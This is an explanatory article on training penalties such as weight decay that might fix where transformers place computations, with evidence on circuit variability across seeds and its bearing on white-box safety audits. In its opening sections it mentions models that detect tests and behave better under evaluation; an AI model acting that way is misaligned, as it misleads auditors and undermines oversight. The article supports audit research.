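# Training penalties that fix where a neural network computes, and whether they help safety audits

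## What an audit looks for inside a network, and why placement is not fixed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Usually, many settings of these values give the same outputs, and they can differ in their *placement*, meaning which units and layers carry out a given computation.

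A *regularizer* is a term added to the training loss (the error score that training lowers), or a rule applied during training, that favours some weight settings over others that fit the data equally well. In the simplest case, training minimises prediction loss + λ × cost, where the cost depends on the weights or on the network's internal activity, and λ sets how much the cost counts. Developers mostly use regularizers to improve accuracy on new data or to shrink a network. Some researchers use them to make the network's internals simpler or more predictable, so that anyone inspecting it knows where to look.

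*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of leading AI developers' safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. The kind of access matters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights, the activations (the values of the network's units as it processes an input) and the ability to train the model further. A *white-box audit* uses weights and activations as well as outputs.

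Demand for such audits has grown because models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should get access to a model's activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect this behavior, because the outputs alone may mislead them.

### The parts and the procedure

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common choice, ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A *layer* is one stage of processing. In a transformer, each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer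 perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

Heads and MLPs pass information to each other through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each position. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the stream after any layer as the sum of the initial representation of the text and everything that heads and MLPs have added so far.

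Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. This is still a hypothesis for large language models. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, with some interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent at least two features, and disabling it disturbs all the features it helps represent.

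An auditor looks for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that could be the mechanism of one behaviour. Suppose the auditor worries that a model refuses dangerous requests mainly when the prompt resembles a safety test. The auditor first chooses a set of prompts and a score, such as the difference in refusal rate between test-like and ordinary prompts. One standard way to search for the circuit is to run the model on two matched prompts, copy the activation of a single component from one run into the other, and record how much the score changes. The components that change it a lot become the candidate circuit.

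Then the auditor tests the candidate by *ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other reference value to see what depends on it. Barez and colleagues set out two complementary measures:

- Necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit ablated ÷ score of the intact model)
- Sufficiency = score with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ score of the intact model

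If the refusal gap is 0.8 in the intact model and 0.2 after the circuit is ablated, necessity is 0.75. This number means little without a comparison, so the auditor also ablates random sets of the same number of components, and checks whether ablating the circuit damages unrelated behaviour. The audit report should include the failures and any part of the behaviour the circuit does not explain.

The necessity and sufficiency tests measure only outputs, so a circuit can score well on both even if the intact model computes those outputs differently. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a circuit matches the full model's internal computation, not just its outputs. Usage varies, and many researchers call a circuit faithful once it passes both tests.

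An audit report of this kind typically names locations in the network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes the usual claim as being that a small set of heads, neurons or features implements a task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, expects two auditors to reach the same conclusion, since that agreement is what makes an audit worth commissioning. This standard has legal weight because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system and its algorithms. A finding that gives a location, such as "the third head in layer nine", would save a great deal of work if the location were the same in the next model, but ordinary training does not guarantee that.

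### A worked example with two neurons

The reason is visible in a network small enough to compute by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output):

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- output = 5h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (3, 1), the neurons take the values 2 and 4, and the output is 10 − 8 = 2. We exchange the two neurons, moving each one's input weights, bias and output weight together. We then double the input weights and bias of the neuron that now comes first, and halve its output weight.

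| Version | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Activations at (3, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | in (1, −1), bias 0, out 5 | in (1, 2), bias −1, out −2 | 2 and 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Reordered | in (1, 2), bias −1, out −2 | in (1, −1), bias 0, out 5 | 4 and 2 | −8 + 10 = 2 |
| Reordered and rescaled | in (2, 4), bias −2, out −1 | in (1, −1), bias 0, out 5 | 8 and 2 | −8 + 10 = 2 |

All three versions also give the same output for every other input. At (1, 2), for example, they all give −8. Reordering only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Rescaling leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so halving the output weight cancels the doubling of the activation.

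An auditor's notes on the original network would no longer be reliable after these changes. In the original network, setting neuron 2 to zero raises the output from 2 to 10, which supports the note "neuron 2 holds the output down". In the reordered network, the same ablation lowers the output to −8. A monitor that raises an alarm when the neuron that holds the output down exceeds 6 would not be triggered in the original network, where that neuron is at 4, but would be in the rescaled version, where it is at 8.

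A *parameter symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out the reordering and rescaling symmetries for a hidden layer of any width. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons) and d independent scale factors for a layer of d neurons.

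These freedoms are easy to remove after training. One can divide each neuron's input weights and bias by the length of its input-weight vector, multiply its output weight by that length, and sort the neurons by their first input weight. All three versions in the table then become the same network, with input weights of about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.71, −0.71) and output weights of about −4.47 and 7.07. This shared network is a *canonical form*, the agreed representative of all the parameter settings that compute the same function.

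*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) points out that ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron with zero input weight outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) fully covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

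### Rotations and layers in a transformer

Transformers have the same kinds of freedom and several more. As Zhao and colleagues note, the heads within a layer can change places if their weights move with them. The numbers in the residual stream are coordinates along a set of axes, and the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it. The function stays identical although the coordinates are completely different, because the adjusted input matrices cancel the rotation before the nonlinear steps. "Coordinate 512 of the stream" therefore need not mean anything in itself.

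Two qualifications apply. First, transformers normalise the stream before each component uses it, often with a separate multiplier for each coordinate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if those multipliers stay in place and differ from one another, the only rotations and reflections left are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Folding the multipliers into the neighbouring weights, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, restores the others. Second, the training procedure may favour some axes even when the architecture does not. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the widely used Adam optimizer does this, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. A preference that arises from the training procedure without being a stated goal is called *implicit bias*.

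The choice of layer is less constrained, and probably causes an auditor more trouble. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes two successive layers as "almost parallel branches". A single step of computation can sit in either layer or be split between them. For example, the two-neuron network could have two layers and a residual stream that carries x₁, x₂ and a running total starting at zero. The first layer can hold both neurons and add 2 to the total while the second does nothing. Alternatively, each layer can hold one neuron, with one adding 10 and the other −8, in either order. The final total is 2 in every case.

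Unlike reordering, this exchange works only if the inputs are still in the stream when the later layer runs, no component in between needs the result, and the receiving layer has spare capacity. Even then, normalisation makes the exchange inexact in a real transformer, because whatever one layer adds changes the scale of everything else the next layer receives. A model with many more layers than a task has steps will often roughly meet these conditions. How much placement actually varies among trained models has to be measured.

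### Three meanings of "canonical"

The claim that a training method produces a canonical network can mean at least three things, some much more useful to an auditor than others.

*Canonical coordinates* are a fixed choice of each neuron's index and scale, and of the axes of the residual stream. For simple networks, a convention applied after training, such as the sorting recipe, can fix most of these without changing the model's behaviour, so a penalty that achieved nothing more would be hard to justify.

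*Canonical placement* fixes which layer, head or other module performs a given computation. Sorting neurons within a layer cannot achieve this, because the computation may be in a different layer. If training could make placement predictable, an auditor could start at the likely location in a new model instead of repeating the whole search.

*Canonical algorithm* specifies which method the network has learned. One model may add numbers by carrying digits and another by recalling stored answers, and the two agree on every sum the second has stored. Similarly, an auditor most needs to distinguish a model that refuses because a request is dangerous from one that refuses because the prompt looks like a test, but the two can produce identical transcripts under testing. They compute different functions over the full set of possible inputs, so no parameter symmetry connects them and no choice of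 representative will turn one into the other.

A penalty may fix one of these and leave the others free. A penalty that emptied a network's later layers would narrow placement, but the neurons in the remaining layers could still come in any order. Two models may run the same algorithm at different depths, or use the same head for different algorithms. Some limits follow from the form of the penalty alone. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) observe in *Seeing is Believing* that the most popular regularizers do not change when neurons within a layer swap places, so they cannot influence the order. In the toy network, the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, is 36 in either order and 48 after the rescaling, so a penalty on it affects scale but not order. A penalty can influence the order only if it depends on each neuron's position.

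Even a strict canonical form would apply only to parameter settings that compute the same function. An auditor compares models trained on different data and from different random starting weights, and these seldom compute exactly the same function. Only experiments can show whether a penalty makes such models place their computations in the same parts of the network.

Whether a penalty of this kind is worth using therefore depends on whether fixing the form makes audits more reliable, and on how much capability it loses and compute it adds. An audit is more reliable if its findings also hold for the next model, a second auditor reaches them too, and they match what the model really does. The developer accepts the lost capability and extra compute for the whole model during training, before anyone knows which behaviours an auditor will ask about.

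## Observations of ordinary models: how much circuits vary

An auditor's description of how a network computes can be unreliable for two reasons. First, many explanations of one trained model may all pass the auditor's tests, so two auditors can study the same model and name different circuits. Second, the computation may move when developers retrain the same architecture from different random starting weights (a different *seed*), so a correct report on one model misleads the auditor of the next. A penalty could solve only one of these problems. If it put a certain head in layer three of every model, for example, auditors could still disagree about which connections around that head matter. Ordinary models have both problems, and any penalty should be compared against how severe the problems are in those models.

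### Many explanations of one small network

Exhaustive counts of circuits exist only for tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

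A circuit also has to be interpreted, because different steps can lead to the same answers. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". For each neuron in each of the 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues listed the logic gates (AND, OR and so on) whose 0s and 1s fit the neuron's activations. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

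They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behave like each formula's intermediate steps. This test is stricter because copying activations between runs has to change the output exactly as the formula predicts. Even so, 159 ways of assigning these steps to neurons scored perfectly, including some for each formula, so by this standard the same weights count as an implementation of either algorithm.

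Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

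These totals miss some explanations, because the search skipped the largest circuits and any interpretation that spreads one gate over several neurons. They probably also include many near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. An auditor can tolerate explanations that differ only by harmless connections, but not ones that differ on which algorithm the network runs. Preferring the simplest circuit does not solve this problem, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation.

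One of their results is more encouraging for penalties. When they trained a network of fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A likely reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare neurons to support alternative explanations. A penalty that removes spare capacity might have a similar effect, although this experiment changed the task and not the training rule.

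### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat an automated search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for five models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. The five models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and the model had to supply the target.

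Their search algorithm goes through the connections between heads and MLP blocks and deletes each one that barely affects the output. They ran it on words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and on a mixed control set. With three fresh samples of words per condition, this produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, each search kept about 3% of the 80,581 connections, and only 21–27% of the selected connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band, compared with 68–73% in the smallest model. Although the selected connections varied, a circuit from one sample of words worked just as well on another, with 99–102% of its original accuracy.

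Circuits for rare and common words also differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the model handles these words by different mechanisms. They took the connections common to all conditions, added those that appeared in only one word-frequency band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In the largest model, accuracy on the other bands rose 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. The extra connections therefore seem to be interchangeable ways of doing the same computation. As a control, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that rely on different components, and the same procedure detected a difference there.

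The main heads were much more stable than the connections. This kind of copying relies on heads that attend to the preceding word and heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. All conditions shared between 85% and 100% of this mechanism. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

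Auditors can therefore repeat the search and keep what recurs, without changing how the model is trained. The study used about 736 hours of GPU time for all its searches, which is little compared with pretraining a large model again. A training penalty also has to do better than repeated searching. The evidence comes mainly from a simple copying task, although a smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

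Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons, building on a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a model, which made it answer a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer, "Simba", instead of the final answer, "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each of three smaller models could answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, giving the neurons in each subset the activations they have when the model answers only the first step.

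Changing the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each worked alone:

| Model | Cases in which the full group changed the answer | Of these, cases with separate subsets that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|
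| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is tentative. It may mean that many small disturbances can change an uncertain answer. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of the effect is plain disruption, and the neurons that can disrupt an answer may not be the ones that normally produce it.

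Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a circuit can pass standard checks and still be misleading. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because those values hardly change from one question to the next. The model's performance depends on these neurons, but the experiment gives no sign that they carry information about the particular city.

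### The same recipe, trained again

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a particular neuron in a particular layer is the wrong level for describing a mechanism. Part of their evidence is a finding from an appendix to Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses sit in different layers in different training runs. The actual finding is somewhat narrower than the citation suggests.

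Rivière and Trott used sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where one word settles whether the lamb is food or an animal. In each of nine training runs of Pythia-14M that differed only in their seed, they looked for the head that attended most strongly from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. This head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. The timing varied much less, and the largest changes came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run.

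These nine comparisons measured only attention. Rivière and Trott showed by ablation that such heads matter, but only in the main released model, not in the nine others. Pythia-14M is also poor at the task, and one of its two main heads mostly attends to the immediately preceding word. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-word heads in general also appear at a predictable time but not in a predictable place, and that in Pythia-14M they tend to be in layer 3 or 4. The two studies may therefore describe largely the same heads. A shift of one layer is also a fairly minor problem, since an auditor who knew about it could search both layers.

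He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report larger differences in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. Their main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt with a different answer, then checked whether the model switched to that answer. They counted the set as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of prompts. They also tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s.

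| Networks | Task accuracy | Size of the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | 100% | 2 neurons in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small, as released | about 99% | 3 heads |
| 5 retrained models with the GPT-2 small architecture | about 99% | 2 heads in each |
| 10 runs of Pythia-160m | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |

The fixed threshold exaggerates some of these differences, because a set that works on 91% of prompts counts and one that works on 89% does not. But the runs differ widely even without a threshold. In one Pythia run, the best single head changed the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best head did so on only 23.6%. An auditor who disabled the best head in each would conclude that only the first model depends on a single component.

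Circuits can change even within a single training run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the best head's share of prompts fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set grew from one head to five. A circuit report on one checkpoint can therefore be out of date by the next, even when the auditor sees no change in behaviour.

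In each of the five retrained GPT-2 models, by contrast, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was sufficient. The smallest circuit may be unique when it has very few components and each is as large as a head.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across models without starting from a task. They trained 26 configurations of small language models, with 50 seeds each for those with two to eight layers and five for those with twelve. For every head in one model, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another model, then averaged the similarity over prompts and models. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most matches still came from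 a similar depth, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

Taking the best match from a whole layer raises the score even for unrelated heads, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads are the same. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble each other closely, so almost any of them will have a good match. In the middle layers, where heads are most distinct, an auditor learns the most from identifying a particular head, but that head is also least likely to reappear in another model. The residual stream was considerably more similar between models than the heads were, by a measure that ignores rotations, so an auditor may do better to look for information in the stream than for the head that put it there.

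Comparing raw weights exaggerates how much circuits vary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a small transformer with two heads that do essentially nothing, although their weights are about as large as those of working heads. Training does not push idle heads towards a common form, so they account for much of the difference in weights between seeds but almost none of the difference in behaviour. A penalty that shrank such heads to zero would make the models' weights more similar without making any working circuit easier to find.

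### Clock and pizza: different algorithms for one task

Networks can also learn different algorithms from the same data. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, 2023) describes two such algorithms. Both represent each number *a* as a point on a circle, at an angle θₐ.

The *clock* solution adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using the identity

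cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine.

The *pizza* solution avoids these products. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2)).

This midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the required angle, so doubling its angle gives the answer. For 9 and 5, which sit at 270 and 150 degrees, the midpoint is at 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

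The factor cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) distinguishes pizza networks from clock networks. It is zero for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. A pizza network needs several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each, to handle such pairs. Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but a pizza network's confidence depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while an ideal clock network's does not.

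Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which solution it learned, and that some networks used both in parallel. A penalty that fixed only where a network computes would not remove this difference.

The evidence for language models is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which the overall mechanism stayed the same across training and model sizes while the components involved changed. They also cite studies, some on small models, in which the mechanism itself varied and the models behaved differently in edge cases, which is the kind of difference a safety audit most needs to catch.

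### Small circuits without special training

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, the usual alternative to neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. The finding bears on one argument for special training, that ordinary neurons are too tangled to use as units of explanation.

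They traced the difference from earlier results to two choices. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient and necessary for choosing between singular and plural verbs. The scores were adjusted for the baseline score that remains when every neuron is set to its average.

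This weakens the case for changing how models are trained just to get a small circuit. However, the tests used simple sentences from four templates, and a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests may need many more neurons. Arora and colleagues also did not check whether a different 200 neurons would do equally well, or whether a retrained model would use similar ones. Yavuz's results suggest that small groups of neurons can have substitutes.

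### Whether a penalty would reduce the variety

Surveys of finished models cannot show how a penalty would affect this variety. If the variety comes mostly from spare routes, as the copying experiments suggest, a penalty on connections might remove the spares and leave one route in each model. Two auditors of the same model would then agree, but which route remains could still depend on the seed and so differ between models. Testing this requires training two groups of models from the same seeds, one with the penalty and one without, and analysing both groups in the same way.

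Bali and colleagues made roughly this comparison. They trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay. With AdamW, heads matched better across seeds in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and the models predicted nearly as well as those trained with Adam. The gain was small in two- and four-layer models with MLP blocks. The middle layers remained the least stable, and the similarity of the residual stream barely changed.

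This is direct evidence that a common regularizer can reduce variation between runs. But the score shows only that a similar attention pattern exists somewhere in the same layer of the other model, not that the head has the same position or belongs to the same circuit.

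## Theory: what weight decay fixes and what it leaves free

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights, because the gradient of (λ/2)w² is λw. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a strength of λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining language models. Since developers already use weight decay, any order it brings to a network's internals requires nothing extra. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads match better across random seeds when models are trained with weight decay, and the theory suggests why it helped only to a limited extent.

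### Balanced scales

Suppose that a signal passes through two weights in a row, u and v, and that the output is right only if uv = 6. Many pairs satisfy this, at different costs:

| u, v | u² + v² |
|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 37 |
| 2, 3 | 13 |
| √6, √6 | 12 |

The penalty u² + v² is never less than 12, because it equals (u − v)² + 2uv and 2uv is always 12. It reaches this minimum when the two weights have the same size, a condition known as *balancedness*.

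With very small steps, training approaches this condition exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the task. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the product uv. Then u changes at the rate −vg − λu and v at the rate −ug − λv. The terms containing g cancel when we compute the rate of change of the imbalance u² − v², leaving −2λ(u² − v²). Without weight decay, the imbalance would keep its starting value.

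A ReLU neuron works the same way, with the length of its input-weight vector as u and the size of its output weight as v. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the squared weights add up to 36. Balancing both neurons lowers this to 2 × √2 × 5 + 2 × √5 × 2 ≈ 23.1 and leaves every output unchanged. Weight decay therefore fixes each neuron's scale, as the sorting recipe does.

For L weights in a row with product p, the lowest penalty is L × |p|^(2/L), reached when all the weights are equal in size. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends this to many such chains side by side, where the lowest penalty is L times the sum of |p|^(2/L) over the chains. As L grows, |p|^(2/L) approaches 1 for every chain with a nonzero product and stays at 0 for the rest. The penalty in a very deep network therefore depends mostly on how many chains are in use and hardly at all on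 how strong they are.

### A price for each neuron

In a two-layer network, the formula gives a balanced neuron with input weights w and output weight a a penalty of 2 × |w| × |a|, so the total penalty is twice the sum of the neurons' strengths, |w| × |a|. A penalty on a sum of absolute values is called an *L1 penalty*, and it penalizes weak neurons much more than a penalty on squares does. Removing a neuron of strength 0.1 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.2, but would lower a penalty on squared strengths by only 0.01. Neurons that contribute almost nothing to accuracy therefore tend to disappear, and Jacot notes that such networks end up with few effective neurons.

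By the same formula, two neurons that respond to the same input direction, each with strength 3, have a total penalty of 6 + 6 = 12. A single neuron of strength 6 also has a penalty of 12. Weight decay therefore does not favour merging them, so a network can keep redundant copies that let two auditors find different circuits for one behaviour.

### Neuron order and axes

As the two-neuron network showed, weight decay cannot fix the order of neurons. It cannot fix the axes of the residual stream either, because rotation preserves length. For example, the squares of the weights sum to 25 for both (3, 4) and (5, 0), so the penalty is the same whether a feature lies along one coordinate or across several. An L1 penalty on the individual weights would differ, at 7 for (3, 4) and 5 for (5, 0).

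Weight decay removes some of the freedom inside an attention head. In the basic design, where a head attends depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so one can apply any invertible change of coordinates to the queries and undo it in the keys. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove a matrix version of balancedness. If the product is ABᵀ, then AᵀA = BᵀB wherever training with the squared-weight penalty converges. The only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the coordinates, so a head's fifth query coordinate still has no fixed meaning.

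### Does weight decay choose a layer?

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes a residual network without normalisation, in which every block receives the same input and can supply the same useful signal. The task requires the blocks' contributions to sum to 8. Each block's strength is the product of one, two or three balanced weights.

| Weights multiplied in each block | One block supplies 8 | Two blocks supply 4 each | Cheaper option |
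|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8² = 64 | 2 × 4² = 32 | Two blocks |
| 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × (2 × 4) = 16 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 × 8^(2/3) = 12 | 2 × 3 × 4^(2/3) ≈ 15.1 | One block |

With k weights per block and m equal blocks, the weight decay penalty is k × 8^(2/k) × m^(1 − 2/k). As m increases, the penalty falls for k = 1, stays the same for k = 2 and rises for k > 2.

A standard ReLU MLP has two layers of weights, so it falls in the row with the tie. The path through which an attention head copies information also falls in that row, provided the attention pattern stays fixed. The gated MLPs in Llama models multiply two projections together before applying a third, which brings them closer to the last row. Weight decay may therefore favour concentration in some architectures and have no effect on it in others.

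Even where concentrating the computation gives a lower penalty, that penalty is 12 whether the computation happens in the third block or the twentieth. Weight decay can influence how many blocks share a computation, but it does not favor any particular block. A penalty has to differ between layers to do that. In a real network, a block's position also affects which inputs are available to it, so the task may narrow the choice.

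### Low rank in attention

Most of the theory concerns rank. Any matrix is a sum of simple maps, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a *singular value* and sends the result along one output direction. The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix is approximately low-rank if a few singular values account for nearly all of its effect.

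Kobayashi and colleagues show that weight decay on two matrices A and B amounts to an L1 penalty on the singular values of their product. The sum of those singular values, the *nuclear norm*, is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries, and equals it when A and B are balanced. Every local minimum of the loss with weight decay is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear norm penalty, among matrices that the head is large enough to represent. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap between the two losses shrinks exponentially fast as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank starts long before training ends.

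The paper solves a simple case exactly, a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs. If the best fit without weight decay has a singular value s, training with weight decay of strength λ reduces it to s − λ when s is greater than λ, and to zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5, singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In a single matrix, the same penalty would divide all five values by 1.5 and leave the matrix at full rank. The low rank comes from multiplying two matrices, and attention has two such products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices.

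The experiments support the direction of the effect, but its size varies between them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and found that a decay of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of both products compared with no decay. Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger models with a more modern set-up. In a model with one billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 left both products near the maximum rank that the head size allows. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–output product close to full rank. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product barely changed at decay values up to 1.0. At higher values, both the rank and the model's performance collapsed.

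The newer result matters more for current models. At the strength developers normally use, weight decay seems to leave attention nearly as high-dimensional as the architecture allows, and whether stronger decay raises prediction loss depends on the length of training. Han and colleagues found the lowest loss at decays between 0.5 and 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At 140 tokens per parameter, the loss rose from 2.609 with a decay of 0.1 to 2.706 with a decay of 1.0, although the models with more decay did better after fine-tuning.

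### Low rank in other layers

A different argument limits the approximate rank of single weight matrices. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is a matrix of rank one. With weight decay, the current weights are a weighted sum of the last n steps' gradients plus a remainder from the older weights. That remainder is the older weights multiplied by (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ, where μ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Once this remainder is small, the weights must be close to a matrix of rank at most nB, where B is the batch size.

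In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) derive an upper bound on the rank of fully connected layers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch. Up to a relative error ε, a layer's rank is at most B × log(2/ε) / (2μλ), where B is the batch size, μ the learning rate and λ the weight decay strength. The result assumes that the overall size of the weights settles during training, but nothing about the data.

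The limit is loose. In a test with layers 10,000 neurons wide, batches of six images, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, it is about 7,100 for ε = 0.3. A language model's batches contain so many tokens that the limit would exceed the width of any of its matrices. But in image classifiers, including a small vision transformer, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, as predicted. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on the rank.

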